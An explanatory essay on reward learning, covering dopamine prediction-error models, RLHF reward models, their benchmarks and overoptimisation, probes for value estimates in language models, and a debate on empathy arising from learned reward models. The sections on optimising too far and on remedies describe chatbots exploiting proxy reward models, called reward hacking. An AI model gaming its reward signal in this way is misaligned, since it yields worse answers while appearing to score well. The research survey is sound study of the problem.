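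Bodily need also affects the dopamine signal. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the activity of rats' dopamine neurons fell below its resting level when the rats tasted salt under normal conditions. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks larger than those seen earlier for sugar.

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded from a review and from studies of dopamine-depleted animals that dopamine causes neither pleasure nor learning about reward. (This is Terry Robinson, not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiment.) They think it makes animals want rewards in the moment. The salt experiment supports their case against a theory in which value comes only from accumulated prediction errors, because the rats' errors with salt had all been negative. But it doesn't rule out a learning signal that works alongside a fresh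 calculation of value.

### One error for each feature

In the original theory, all dopamine neurons broadcast the same number. Recordings from mice in a virtual maze contradict this. The mice ran down a corridor, saw towers on both sides, and earned a reward if they turned towards the side with more towers. During the run, some dopamine neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to the direction of its view, and others to towers on one side. At the end, nearly all of them responded to the reward.

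A model from 2022 explains this by splitting the error into parts. Each dopamine neuron receives input about only one feature *φ*ᵢ of the latent state, with its weight *w*ᵢ, and computes

*δ*ᵢ = *r*/*N* + *w*ᵢ(*γφ*ᵢ′ − *φ*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of features. Before the reward comes, *r* is 0, so each neuron reflects only changes in its own feature. When the reward arrives, all of them receive the same share of it. The sum over all neurons is exactly the original *δ*.

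For example, suppose a tower appears on the left and changes a feature with weight 0.3 from 0 to 1. At the same time, the mouse's progress changes a feature with weight 0.5 from 0.4 to 0.5. Without a discount, the two neurons' errors are 0.3 and 0.05. A researcher who recorded only the first neuron might take it for a tower detector, and one who recorded only the second might take it for a position detector, but their errors add up to the total change in value, 0.35.

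The model got realistic features from an artificial neural network trained on the same maze. The network turned the pictures into 64 features and learned to choose a side about as accurately as the mice. Its errors varied from unit to unit during the run and became similar at the reward, as in the recordings.

The model also predicted that a tower on the side already ahead would produce a larger error than a tower on the side behind, because adding to the lead makes a correct choice more likely. A plain tower detector would not show this difference. When the researchers reanalysed the mouse recordings, neurons that preferred one side responded much more strongly to towers on the side that was ahead.

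In this model, reward is still a single number and only the latent state is a long vector, so the variety among dopamine neurons does not mean that reward has many dimensions. If dopamine from different neurons mixes thoroughly in the striatum, the model learns the same values as the original theory and generalises equally well.

The variety has other explanations. Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Neurons Map Future Rewards, Not Just Past Ones* reports work in which neurons differ in the timing and size of the rewards they predict. Together, such neurons would represent a distribution over future rewards, not just the average.

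### One value for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, split the reward instead of the state. In an earlier version of the work, Millidge and colleagues pointed out that standard models assume a fixed reward function, whereas an animal's changes with its hunger and thirst. Their agent therefore learns a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food and water, each with its own prediction error:

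*δ*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *γV*ᵢ(*z′*) − *V*ᵢ(*z*)

It then adds the values together, weighted by its present needs:

*V*(*z*) = *m*₁*V*₁(*z*) + *m*₂*V*₂(*z*) + …

Suppose one path has a food value of 0.8 and a water value of 0.1, and another has 0.2 and 0.7. A hungry animal with weights of 1 for food and 0.1 for water values the paths at 0.81 and 0.27. When it becomes thirsty and the weights swap, the values become 0.18 and 0.72, so it switches paths at once, without receiving any new reward. The mathematics is the same as for successor features, with kinds of reward as the features and bodily needs as the weights.

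The same scheme can reproduce the rats' switch to salt. If the brain predicts salt separately from other rewards, and lack of sodium changes the weight on that prediction from negative to positive, the lever becomes attractive as soon as the deprived rat sees it. How well this generalises depends on the weights. The brain has to treat salt as a separate kind of reward before the animal ever needs it, and some inborn mechanism has to set the right weight in a state the animal has never experienced.

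The model predicts that a dopamine neuron will respond more to some kinds of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues tested this by reanalysing recordings from an experiment that used both foods and fluids. Some neurons responded more to signs of food and others to signs of fluid. The dataset was small and came from a single monkey, and Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary.

The feature-specific model predicts something different, since in that model every neuron gets the same share of any reward. The maze recordings don't show which prediction is right, because they compared reward with no reward, not different kinds of reward. A better experiment would give the same animal food and water in different states of need and record many neurons at the moment of delivery.

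There is also evidence against keeping rewards entirely separate. When an animal already expects one good outcome and a different one of similar worth arrives instead, it may learn little about a newly added cue. Reward bases combine values for choosing but train each value with its own error, so under that scheme the animal should learn a good deal about the cue. Such experiments suggest that the brain compares different rewards on a common scale at some stage of learning.

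### Errors that grow on the way to a goal

Another puzzle is that dopamine often rises steadily as an animal approaches a familiar reward. If every state already had the right value, each step would match the animal's expectation and the prediction error would stay near zero.

Work published in 2026 explains these *dopamine ramps* by combining two estimates of value. A slow system stores values learned from past errors, *V*_TD. A faster one infers values from a world model, *V*_MB. The inferred values help to set the target for learning, but the prediction they correct is the stored value alone:

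*δ* = *r* + *γ*[*kV*_MB(*z′*) + (1 − *k*)*V*_TD(*z′*)] − *V*_TD(*z*)

Suppose a mouse has just discovered a reward of 1 at the end of a track and all its stored values are still zero. It knows its distance from the reward, so it can infer a value of *γ*ⁿ when it is *n* steps away. With *γ* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.5, the error rises from 0.17 ten steps from the reward to 0.30 five steps away and 0.45 on the last step. These errors gradually correct the stored values, and the ramp disappears once the stored and inferred values agree.

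Several recordings fit this account. Ramps appear within a few trials in a new place, shrink over long training, and return when the experimenter moves the rewards. If an animal finds more or less than expected at a goal, the ramp changes on its next visit, even when it arrives by a different route. In a virtual corridor, sudden jumps towards the goal produce extra bursts, which suggests that dopamine follows changes in value rather than value itself.

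Other theories can explain part of this. One attributes the ramps to the animal's uncertainty about where it is, and both it and the newer model reproduce what happens when the corridor gradually darkens. The newer model also relies heavily on assumptions. Its simulated animal already knows the distances between places, and *k* is fixed at 0.5 for convenience.

If the model is right, a brain can use only a map and a new estimate of the reward at the goal to revise the values of places along a route it has not taken since the reward changed. In the simulations, revising values this way made learning faster. Dreamer does something similar when it trains a value function in imagination. But the animal has already visited the goal and received its reward, so the ramps show how a known reward affects the values of other states, but not how the brain judges an outcome it has never had.

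### Fewer dimensions through attention

All these models take the latent state as given. Other research suggests that the brain makes reward learning manageable by reducing the state to the few dimensions that matter for the task. Someone crossing a street needs to know the speed and distance of the nearest car, whereas someone hailing a taxi needs to know its colour and whether its light is on. According to this view, the brain attends to different features of the same scene in each case and learns about reward only from those features.

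The evidence comes from a game in which people repeatedly chose between three pictures that varied in shape, colour and texture. Only one of these dimensions at a time affected the chance of winning. When it was shape, for instance, circles might win 75% of the time and each of the other shapes 25%. The relevant dimension changed after a few dozen choices.

With three shapes, three colours and three textures, there are 27 possible pictures but only nine features. The model that best described people's choices learned a value for each feature and weighted it by attention:

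*V* = *a*₁*v*_shape + *a*₂*v*_colour + *a*₃*v*_texture

The same weights determined how much each feature's value changed after a prediction error. Someone who attends only to shape therefore has three values to learn, and a win with a striped green circle immediately raises the value of every other circle, including ones they have never seen. A model that learned a separate value for each whole picture fitted the choices less well, and so did one that weighed all the evidence ideally.

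The instructions made this strategy attractive by telling the players that only one dimension mattered. The model also does not explain how people decide what to attend to, and somebody who attends to the wrong dimension will generalise confidently but wrongly. A useful state must also include things that are out of sight, such as which country one is in when deciding where to look for traffic. The researcher argues that the orbitofrontal cortex holds this compact state and supplies it to other brain areas.

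Attention and a rich world model are compatible. The cortex could represent a scene in detail while the reward-learning system uses only part of it, so the regression would have fewer dimensions and the animal would need fewer rewards to learn. But the two views make different predictions about details unrelated to reward. In the artificial network trained on the mouse maze, a repeating pattern on the walls affected the feature-specific errors. If attention had already removed everything irrelevant, dopamine neurons should not respond to such a pattern. No experiment has tested the wall pattern in mice, but their dopamine neurons did respond to other features that seemed irrelevant to the reward, so any filtering is probably incomplete.

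The salt experiment suggests why it would be a mistake to filter out every detail that doesn't affect current reward. During training, a rat needed to know only that one lever predicted something unpleasant. If it had remembered nothing else, a lack of sodium could not have made that lever attractive. But the rats also remembered that the unpleasant thing was salt, which made no difference to their reward until they lacked sodium.

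## Language models: reward models trained on human comparisons

A company that trains a chatbot can't write a function that measures how good an answer is, and it can't pay people to read every answer the chatbot produces in training. So it pays people to compare some pairs of answers, trains a reward model to predict their choices, and trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Engineers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

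The mapping is the same as in the charging robot. A language model turns a prompt and an answer into a hidden vector, which is the latent state. In Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open model, this vector has 4,096 numbers. A small head turns the vector into one number. The true reward is the judgement a person would give, which is unknown until someone reads the answer.

Dreamer's reward head scores every moment, whereas a reward model for text usually scores a whole answer at once. The chatbot writes real candidate answers without rolling out a world model, so the reward model never has to score an imagined state that has drifted. But the chatbot's answers change as it trains, so the reward model has to score answers unlike the ones people compared. Training the reward model usually adjusts the network beneath the head too, so the features change while the head learns to use them.

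### From choices to scores

The standard method is the *Bradley–Terry* model of 1952. If two answers to the same prompt have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1, which gives a 73% probability that the person chooses the first answer. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if the person chose the second.

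Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. A score of 0 for an answer therefore means nothing by itself, unlike the robot's reward of 0, which means that no current flows. The loss also never compares answers to different prompts. If 73 out of 100 people prefer the first answer, the best-fitting difference is 1, whether everyone was nearly undecided or two camps disagreed strongly.

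### What pretraining contributes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained most of their reward models on 90,000 comparisons. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so the total is at most about 11 kilobytes. That is too little to learn English from, let alone how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. The language model has already learned most of this by predicting text. If its hidden vector contains the right features, the comparisons are only needed to determine the weight of each feature, and linear regression can do that with tens of thousands of examples.

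Experiments with different starting models support this explanation. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from different language models on the same sets of comparisons. On maths, those built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good at maths, beat those built on Llama models ten times its size. The choice of comparisons made no clear difference to maths scores.

Even with pretraining, a reward model needs far more than a handful of comparisons. Gao and colleagues' reward models, whatever their size, did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Training on four times as many comparisons helped a lot, whereas going over the same ones four times didn't help. Larger models did not need fewer comparisons before they started to improve, contrary to what one would expect, though Gao and colleagues warn that other results of theirs contradict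 this finding.

### Rewriting the test

The first benchmark for reward models, *RewardBench* (2024), consists of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Within a year, the best models exceeded 95% accuracy.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered those pairs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors and putting quotation marks around them. In the maths pairs, the correct answer always stood in a typeset box and the wrong one always followed the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. The reward model had relied partly on the format, like a robot that has learned to expect current from white boxes.

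All ten of the leading models tested lost accuracy, and some scored below 50% on the more adversarial changes, such as adding the comment "bad" after each line of the correct program. The most accurate of the seven models with a scalar head lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Accuracy fell even with ordinary typing errors, though some of the other tests are far from ordinary use (one shifts every letter of the prompt 13 places along the alphabet), and the automatic paraphrases may not always have kept the meaning.

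### Harder questions and other tastes

Malik and colleagues built a harder benchmark from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. The best model averaged 84%. It recognised off-topic answers 98% of the time, but picked the answer that obeyed a precise instruction, such as to avoid the letter *u*, only 66% of the time.

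In both benchmarks, one answer is simply better. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models notice that different people want different things. They had language models write four answers to each question in different styles, then write a prompt for each answer that made it the most suitable one. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise wording, while a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Here too, the reward model picks one answer out of four:

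| Reward model | Malik and colleagues' benchmark | Zhou and Li's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 47% |
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3 8B | 78% | 49% |
| URM, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 45% |
| Skywork V1, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 42% |

The same models score about 30 to 40 points lower when all four answers are acceptable and the best one depends on the prompt. They seem to have learned what people like on average much better than how to infer from a prompt what a particular person wants. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because language models wrote the material and did most of the quality control, and people inspected only a fifth of the material.

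Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether gains on one dataset of comparisons carry over to another. They trained a small teacher on human choices from one dataset, had it label more pairs from that dataset, and trained a larger student on the teacher's labels. One student, trained on Anthropic's comparisons of harmless and harmful answers, beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new pairs from the same dataset, but by 0.52 points on RAIL, another dataset about harm. These differences are small and averaged over three training runs, but a developer who had tested only on the first dataset would have overestimated the gain on RAIL.

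All these tests use pairs chosen in advance. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the cases where two reward models disagree most, and have a judge decide only those. This requires fewer labels, since a case on which both models agree can't show which is better.

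### Accuracy and usefulness in training

Developers want a reward model that improves their chatbot, and benchmark accuracy predicts this well for one use and badly for another.

The first use is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the chatbot writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers to questions in maths, programming, general knowledge and other areas. The correlation between a reward model's score on their benchmark and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87.

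The second use is reinforcement learning. They trained the same chatbot with 17 different reward models. The chatbot initially averaged 54 on a set of standard tests, and a version trained on the comparisons without a separate reward model reached 60. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but all those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 69 raised the chatbot's average to roughly 60, unless they were badly matched to it. Some of the highest-scoring reward models were badly matched and helped little. They had been built on a different version of Llama from the chatbot, although both versions descended from the same base model.

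Other papers have also found a weak link between a reward model's benchmark score and the results of training with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, a higher score on the original benchmark went with worse results after training. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks were used to train separate copies of the same chatbot. The predicted reward rose steadily for both copies, but on independent tests one kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

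A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can change the chatbot's behaviour much more than picking the best of 16 answers does. Picking the best of 16 moves the behaviour by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 1.8, so the chosen answers are still typical of the chatbot. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, the reward model scores only the chatbot's own current answers, whereas a benchmark contains answers from other models. The paper adds that the spread of the scores matters too. A reward model that ranks two answers correctly but scores them at 0.51 and 0.49 has perfect accuracy on that pair, yet does almost nothing to train the chatbot towards the better one.

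### Optimising too far

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, to label the comparisons instead. They trained smaller *proxy* models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

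The gold score first rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model. For best-of-*n*, that divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold scores fitted these curves:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *α* sets the early gain and *β* sets the later damage, and their values differ between methods. For best-of-*n*, suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. The whole gain is lost when *d* reaches 4, which means picking the best of about 24 million.

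Gao and colleagues chose the first curve after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both allowed higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on the divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

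Some later methods, such as *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits such methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. So the problem remains, and the chatbot itself now has to generalise from the comparisons, much as an agent without a planner relies on its value function or policy to generalise. The chatbot may do this less well than a reward model. On Zhou and Li's benchmark, a reward model built on Tulu 3 8B picked the right answer 39% of the time, and a DPO version of the same model only 31%.

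Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simple model with normally distributed true rewards, the average gain is at most

*σ*√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the permitted divergence, *σ* the standard deviation of the true rewards, and *p* the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of *N* normal draws lies roughly *σ*√(2 ln *N*) above the average. If every answer is relevant (*p* = 1) and *K* is large, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8*σ* and 300,000 allow 5.2*σ*. Five hundred times the data raises the limit by 37%. The permitted divergence should grow just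 as slowly, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in *M* explained 57%. Using ln *M* itself explained 99.0%, but fitted slightly worse for the larger proxies.

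The good fit does not confirm the explanation, because the theory leaves out most of what a reward model does. It treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so comparisons give no information about answers that were not compared. In the experiment, none of the test prompts had appeared in training, so a proxy that could not generalise would have gained nothing. Several slowly growing curves could also look alike over this range. Aouad and colleagues still want to test their rule with human preferences and by actually training the language model, since they only reselected or reweighted answers it had already written.

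### Remedies

If the logarithmic rule holds, adding more comparisons of the same kind improves a reward model slowly. Adding different kinds of comparisons may help more. Malik and colleagues trained on two collections. One helped more with safety and staying on topic, and the other helped more with factual accuracy. Training on both gave a better average than training on either alone for every language model they tried.

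**Equal scores for paraphrases.** Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict human ratings *s* and to give an answer *y* and its paraphrase *y′* similar scores. For each answer, the loss is

(*R̂*(*y*) − *s*)² + *α*(*R̂*(*y*) − *R̂*(*y′*))²,

where *α* (10 in their main tests) sets the weight of the second term. These are the accuracies with and without that term:

| | Original pairs: without | with | Altered pairs: without | with |
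|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The model did worse on the familiar pairs but better on the altered pairs in every category except safety. It was also more robust to changes that were nothing like paraphrases. When it was used for best-of-64 sampling and for training, a language model judge preferred the resulting answers to those obtained with the ordinary reward model in up to 59% of cases.

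Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset damages general features that the language model learned from text, so they penalised the squared distance between the reward model's hidden states and those of the original language model. In one case, this raised the student's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points. The method came first or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with other ways of training the student. However, a student's advantage doesn't always transfer to other datasets. One student beat its teacher by 0.33 points on its own dataset and by 4.69 on a second, but fell 2.61 points behind on a third.

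In their review of earlier work, Aouad and colleagues note that ensembles and pessimism both reduce over-optimisation. One study they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles, in the words of its title, "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Mistakes shared by every model in an ensemble, such as overrating apologies, would remain.

A **generative reward model** is a language model that gives its verdict as text, often after writing out its reasons. On Malik and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80% as a judge, below the best model with a scalar head, but it scored higher in maths (90% against 78%). Accuracy also depends heavily on how the model is asked to judge. On Zhou and Li's benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B picked the right answer 44% of the time with one method and 20% with another that rated each answer separately. The lower figure is below chance, probably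 because tied ratings count as errors.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reasons. Le and colleagues come closer with SEAM, an earlier method in which the large model writes reasons and the small teacher then chooses the label. With one set of training data, the student scored 10 and 6 points higher than its teacher on two unfamiliar datasets, but 16 points lower on the dataset it was trained on. Generative reward models can also be over-optimised, since the reward model behind the collapse in *R-Align* was generative.

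Of these remedies, paraphrase training has the strongest evidence, because it improved both the reward model's accuracy on altered text and the answers the model selected. The other remedies were tested in different ways, so their results can't be compared directly.

### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a learned reward model because a program can check the answer. A single line of code can check without error whether an answer avoids the letter *u*, whereas the best learned model is wrong on a third of such instructions. A program can also compare the result of a calculation with the known solution or run software on test cases. Developers call training on such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

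A program can check any text the chatbot might write against a maths problem's known solution, so such a problem needs no reward model, just as chess doesn't.

But a check covers only what it measures. An empty reply would satisfy an instruction to avoid the letter *u*, so Malik and colleagues checked by hand that following an instruction had not spoiled the answer. A program that marks maths must first find the final result in the text, and they considered this so unreliable that they verified every maths question by hand. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct result, and software can pass every test but fail on an untested input. Programs also cannot check whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

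Even a perfect check works only on a finished answer, so a language model halfway through a proof still has to estimate its chance of success, as a chess program does in the middle of a game.

### Looking for an estimate inside the model

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a value estimate in the hidden states of several language models, some trained with verifiable rewards. They trained a *probe*, a small network that reads a hidden state and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Because the reward is given for a correct answer, this prediction is an estimate of value.

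They then removed the probe's least important inputs and found that less than 1% of the numbers in the hidden state predicted success about as well as all of them. They call these numbers value neurons. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the probe scored the first higher 67% of the time on average before the model began its answer, where guessing gives 50%. Question length alone achieved 62%, and did better than the probe for the smallest model. By the end of the answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

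To find out whether the same neurons matter for other tasks, Xu and colleagues selected them with a probe trained on maths problems, set them to zero in one early layer, and tested the model again:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 75% | 37% |
| School maths | 93% | 53% |
| Science questions | 82% | 66% |
| Factual recall, first set | 43% | 46% |
| Factual recall, second set | 27% | 24% |

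The damage extends to science questions but largely not to factual recall. Probes trained separately on the two kinds of maths and on science questions also selected more of the same neurons than chance would predict. But neither result shows that a probe trained on maths can predict success in science. The neurons might carry something that all reasoning needs and that happens to correlate with success. Xu and colleagues also raise the possibility that the neurons are simply unusually active, and they call their evidence preliminary.

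A second probe predicts how much each new paragraph changes the chance of a correct answer, like the reward prediction error in theories of dopamine. Xu and colleagues had three language models write four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one with the highest prediction from the probe. This raised average accuracy on competition maths to 72%, from 66% when they picked candidates at random. They trained the probe on the same maths benchmark, so it is unknown whether it helps on other tasks. One could test this by using it, without retraining, to choose the next step in a computer program or a legal argument.

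## A disputed case: whether reward learned for oneself extends to others

Some misgeneralisation may be welcome. A woman has only ever felt her own pain. But if her brain represents "he is in pain" much as it represents "I am in pain", a reward model trained on her own pain may also predict something bad when she watches him suffer, which gives her a reason to help. Millidge thinks empathy comes from this error, but Byrnes thinks experience would correct it almost at once.

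### Millidge's argument

Biologists usually explain empathy by its benefits, since animals that help others tend to get help in return. Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that mammals would have a basic form of it even without those benefits. To his case for learned reward models he adds three steps:

1. A good world model uses many of the same features for an event whoever it happens to. To keep self and others entirely apart, it would have to learn every concept twice, with at least twice the storage and twice the data.
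2. The latent states for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" are therefore close together.
3. A smooth reward model gives similar outputs for nearby states, so some of the reward learned for the first state carries over to the second.

An agent whose true reward is entirely selfish could come to care about others in this way.

Millidge applies the argument to only part of what people call empathy. Working out what someone else thinks and feels requires only a good world model, and AIXI could do it without caring. The wish to help comes from the reward model, while wincing at another person's injury comes from a separate system around the amygdala, which predicts bodily reflexes and misgeneralises in the same way.

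He draws several predictions from this account:

- Empathy should be stronger towards those who resemble the agent, and it should vary by degrees. People do empathise more with their own group and with closely related species.
- Larger world models and reward models may extend empathy further, although they may also draw finer distinctions.
- Nearly all mammals should show some empathy.
- Networks trained among other agents should develop "mirror neurons", units that respond to an action whoever performs it.
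- Psychopaths should have poor reward models in general, and so have other problems too, such as difficulty learning from punishment.

The predictions about similarity and mammals are weak tests, because an evolved instinct to help relatives and allies would produce much the same pattern. The prediction about larger models allows for either result.

Millidge accepts that evolution and learning reshape the basic response. He cites a study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents whose brains at first responded to suffering on both sides, then suppressed the response to the other side.

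### Byrnes's reply

*Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) compares tofu with feta. They look alike and people eat both with a fork, so by Millidge's reasoning, someone who likes tofu should also tend to like feta. But adults who have tried both don't confuse their feelings about them. The world model has to separate the two because they taste different and have different ingredients, and the reward model then learns a value for each.

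Byrnes applies the same reasoning to "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu". I chew, taste the food and get full only in the first case, so a world model that failed to separate the two would make bad predictions. Once it separates them, the reward model can learn that only the first brings a reward, because it receives a correction every time Ahmed eats and I taste nothing.

He grants that there may be a brief effect early in life. A baby who likes hugs might at first enjoy seeing somebody else get one. He also accepts that the two thoughts will always share some neurons, such as those for the concept of tofu. But he thinks the shared motivation would not last five minutes. He also doesn't think a small remnant could explain empathy, since people have submitted to torture out of empathy.

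### Both accounts in one small model

A linear reward model with two features can reproduce both accounts. The first feature is 1 if somebody is eating, and the second is 1 if the situation concerns the agent itself. The agent eating is then (1, 1), and someone else eating is (1, 0). As in the radiator example, the model's weights are the smallest that fit the data.

| Cases the agent has experienced | Weight on "eating" | Weight on "self" | Prediction for another's eating |
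|---|---|---|---|
| Own eating, reward 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Also another's eating, reward 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Also itself not eating, reward 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first row shows Millidge's effect and the second shows Byrnes's correction. The correction also generalises because the model has no feature for *which* other person is eating, so watching Ahmed eat once removes the effect for everybody else.

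Weights of (0, 1) fail on the third row, where the agent is hungry and has no food, because they predict a reward of 1 whenever the situation concerns the agent. No pair of weights fits all three cases, and the best compromise brings back a predicted reward of one third for another's eating. More data of the same kind will not remove this error. If the agent also has a feature for the combination "I am eating", putting all the weight on that feature fits all three cases. Byrnes's argument implies that a good world model will have such a feature, because the agent needs it to predict when it will taste food. A nonlinear reward head could also compute the combination itself.

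Similarity determines how large the effect is at first, but not whether it lasts. If 80 of 100 equally strong features are the same for self and other, the model's first prediction for the other is 0.8, but the 20 features that differ are enough for the model to learn to fit both cases exactly.

Byrnes considered whether *regularisation*, a training penalty on large weights, might preserve the effect, but did not see how. In the two-case model, it preserves a little of the effect. With one example of each case and a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the prediction for another's eating settles at 0.08 instead of 0. This prediction shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

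### What they still disagree about

Byrnes first raised his objection in the comments on Millidge's essay, using chocolate as the example. Millidge agreed that such corrections happen a lot. He said that people generally lose empathy with age and experience, and become less sensitive to things they have often watched. He suggested that some empathy survives because another part of the brain receives the false prediction, checks whether it concerns a friend or an enemy, and supplies a real reward or punishment. People would then share a friend's happiness and take pleasure in an enemy's misfortune.

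With this reply, Millidge gives up much of the claim that lasting empathy arises automatically from a reward model. Byrnes also thinks the brain has some evolved mechanism for it. He suggested that the brain detects when a thought is a simulation of someone else's experience, and then withholds the error signal. He found Millidge's version too vague, because it doesn't specify how the brain would recognise a friend or turn one signal into many social emotions.

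They still differ on how complete the correction is without such a mechanism. Byrnes admits that he still cringes slightly when he sees somebody punched in the stomach. He explains that the brain should correct this kind of false alarm only weakly. If a flash in the corner of the eye comes before a blow 2% of the time, it is worth tensing the stomach at every flash, because fifty needless cringes do less harm than one serious injury. He also rarely sees a punch at close range, so he gets few corrections. But he thinks the brain devotes far more neurons to judging whether a plan is good than to deciding when to cringe, so it should learn to distinguish self from other much better when judging plans.

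Millidge's mechanism therefore plausibly plays a role in rare, alarming events and a much smaller one in everyday kindness. Another commenter predicted that strong optimisation would remove the effect, and Millidge agreed that it probably would. He now presents the effect as a starting point that AI designers could strengthen by further training.

### Rats that avoid hurting other rats

Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, gave 24 rats a choice between two levers, each of which delivered one sugar pellet. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, that lever also gave an electric shock to a rat in the next compartment. Each of the 24 rats had previously received four shocks itself.

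Nine of the 24 rats switched levers significantly, using the harmful lever 25% to 80% less. In a control group without shocks, one rat in 14 switched. None of eight switched when the neighbour was shocked regardless of which lever they pressed, so distress alone was not enough. Some rats also gave up food to avoid the harmful lever. Three of seven switched when it gave two pellets and the other lever gave one, but none of 11 did when it gave three.

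Among 14 rats that had never been shocked, only two switched, which is consistent with chance. This fits Millidge's account, because a reward model without experience of shocks has no learned value to extend to another rat's shock. But an evolved mechanism might also depend on the animal's own experience, or being shocked might have made the other rats more fearful. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues urge caution about this comparison and suggest repeating it with a different kind of stress.

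The switching lasted for all three days of testing, even though a rat feels no shock when it watches its neighbour get one. This seems to count against a quick correction, but the experiment forced each rat to press the harmful lever only twice a day. A rat that otherwise avoided the lever had few chances to learn that the shocks did not affect it, just as a planner rarely corrects its underestimates. Making rats watch many shocks that they cannot prevent could separate the accounts better. If their aversion fades, as ordinary fear does when nothing bad follows, it is probably leftover generalisation, but if it persists, something else must be sustaining it.

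The rats may also have switched because the neighbour's reactions reminded them of their own shocks and made them afraid for themselves. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues consider this sufficient to explain their results. This explanation is close to Millidge's account, which doesn't require the animal to intend any kindness.

Two other experiments test the premises. *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports neurons that responded both when a rat felt pain and when it saw another rat receive shocks. A decoder trained only on the second situation could also estimate the intensity of the rat's own pain. Most of these neurons did not respond to a sound that the rat had learned to fear, so they were not simply signalling danger. When Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues shut down this area with a drug, the rats stopped avoiding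 the harmful lever. The shared representation therefore exists and seems to matter for behaviour, but Byrnes accepts that representations overlap, so this doesn't decide between the accounts.

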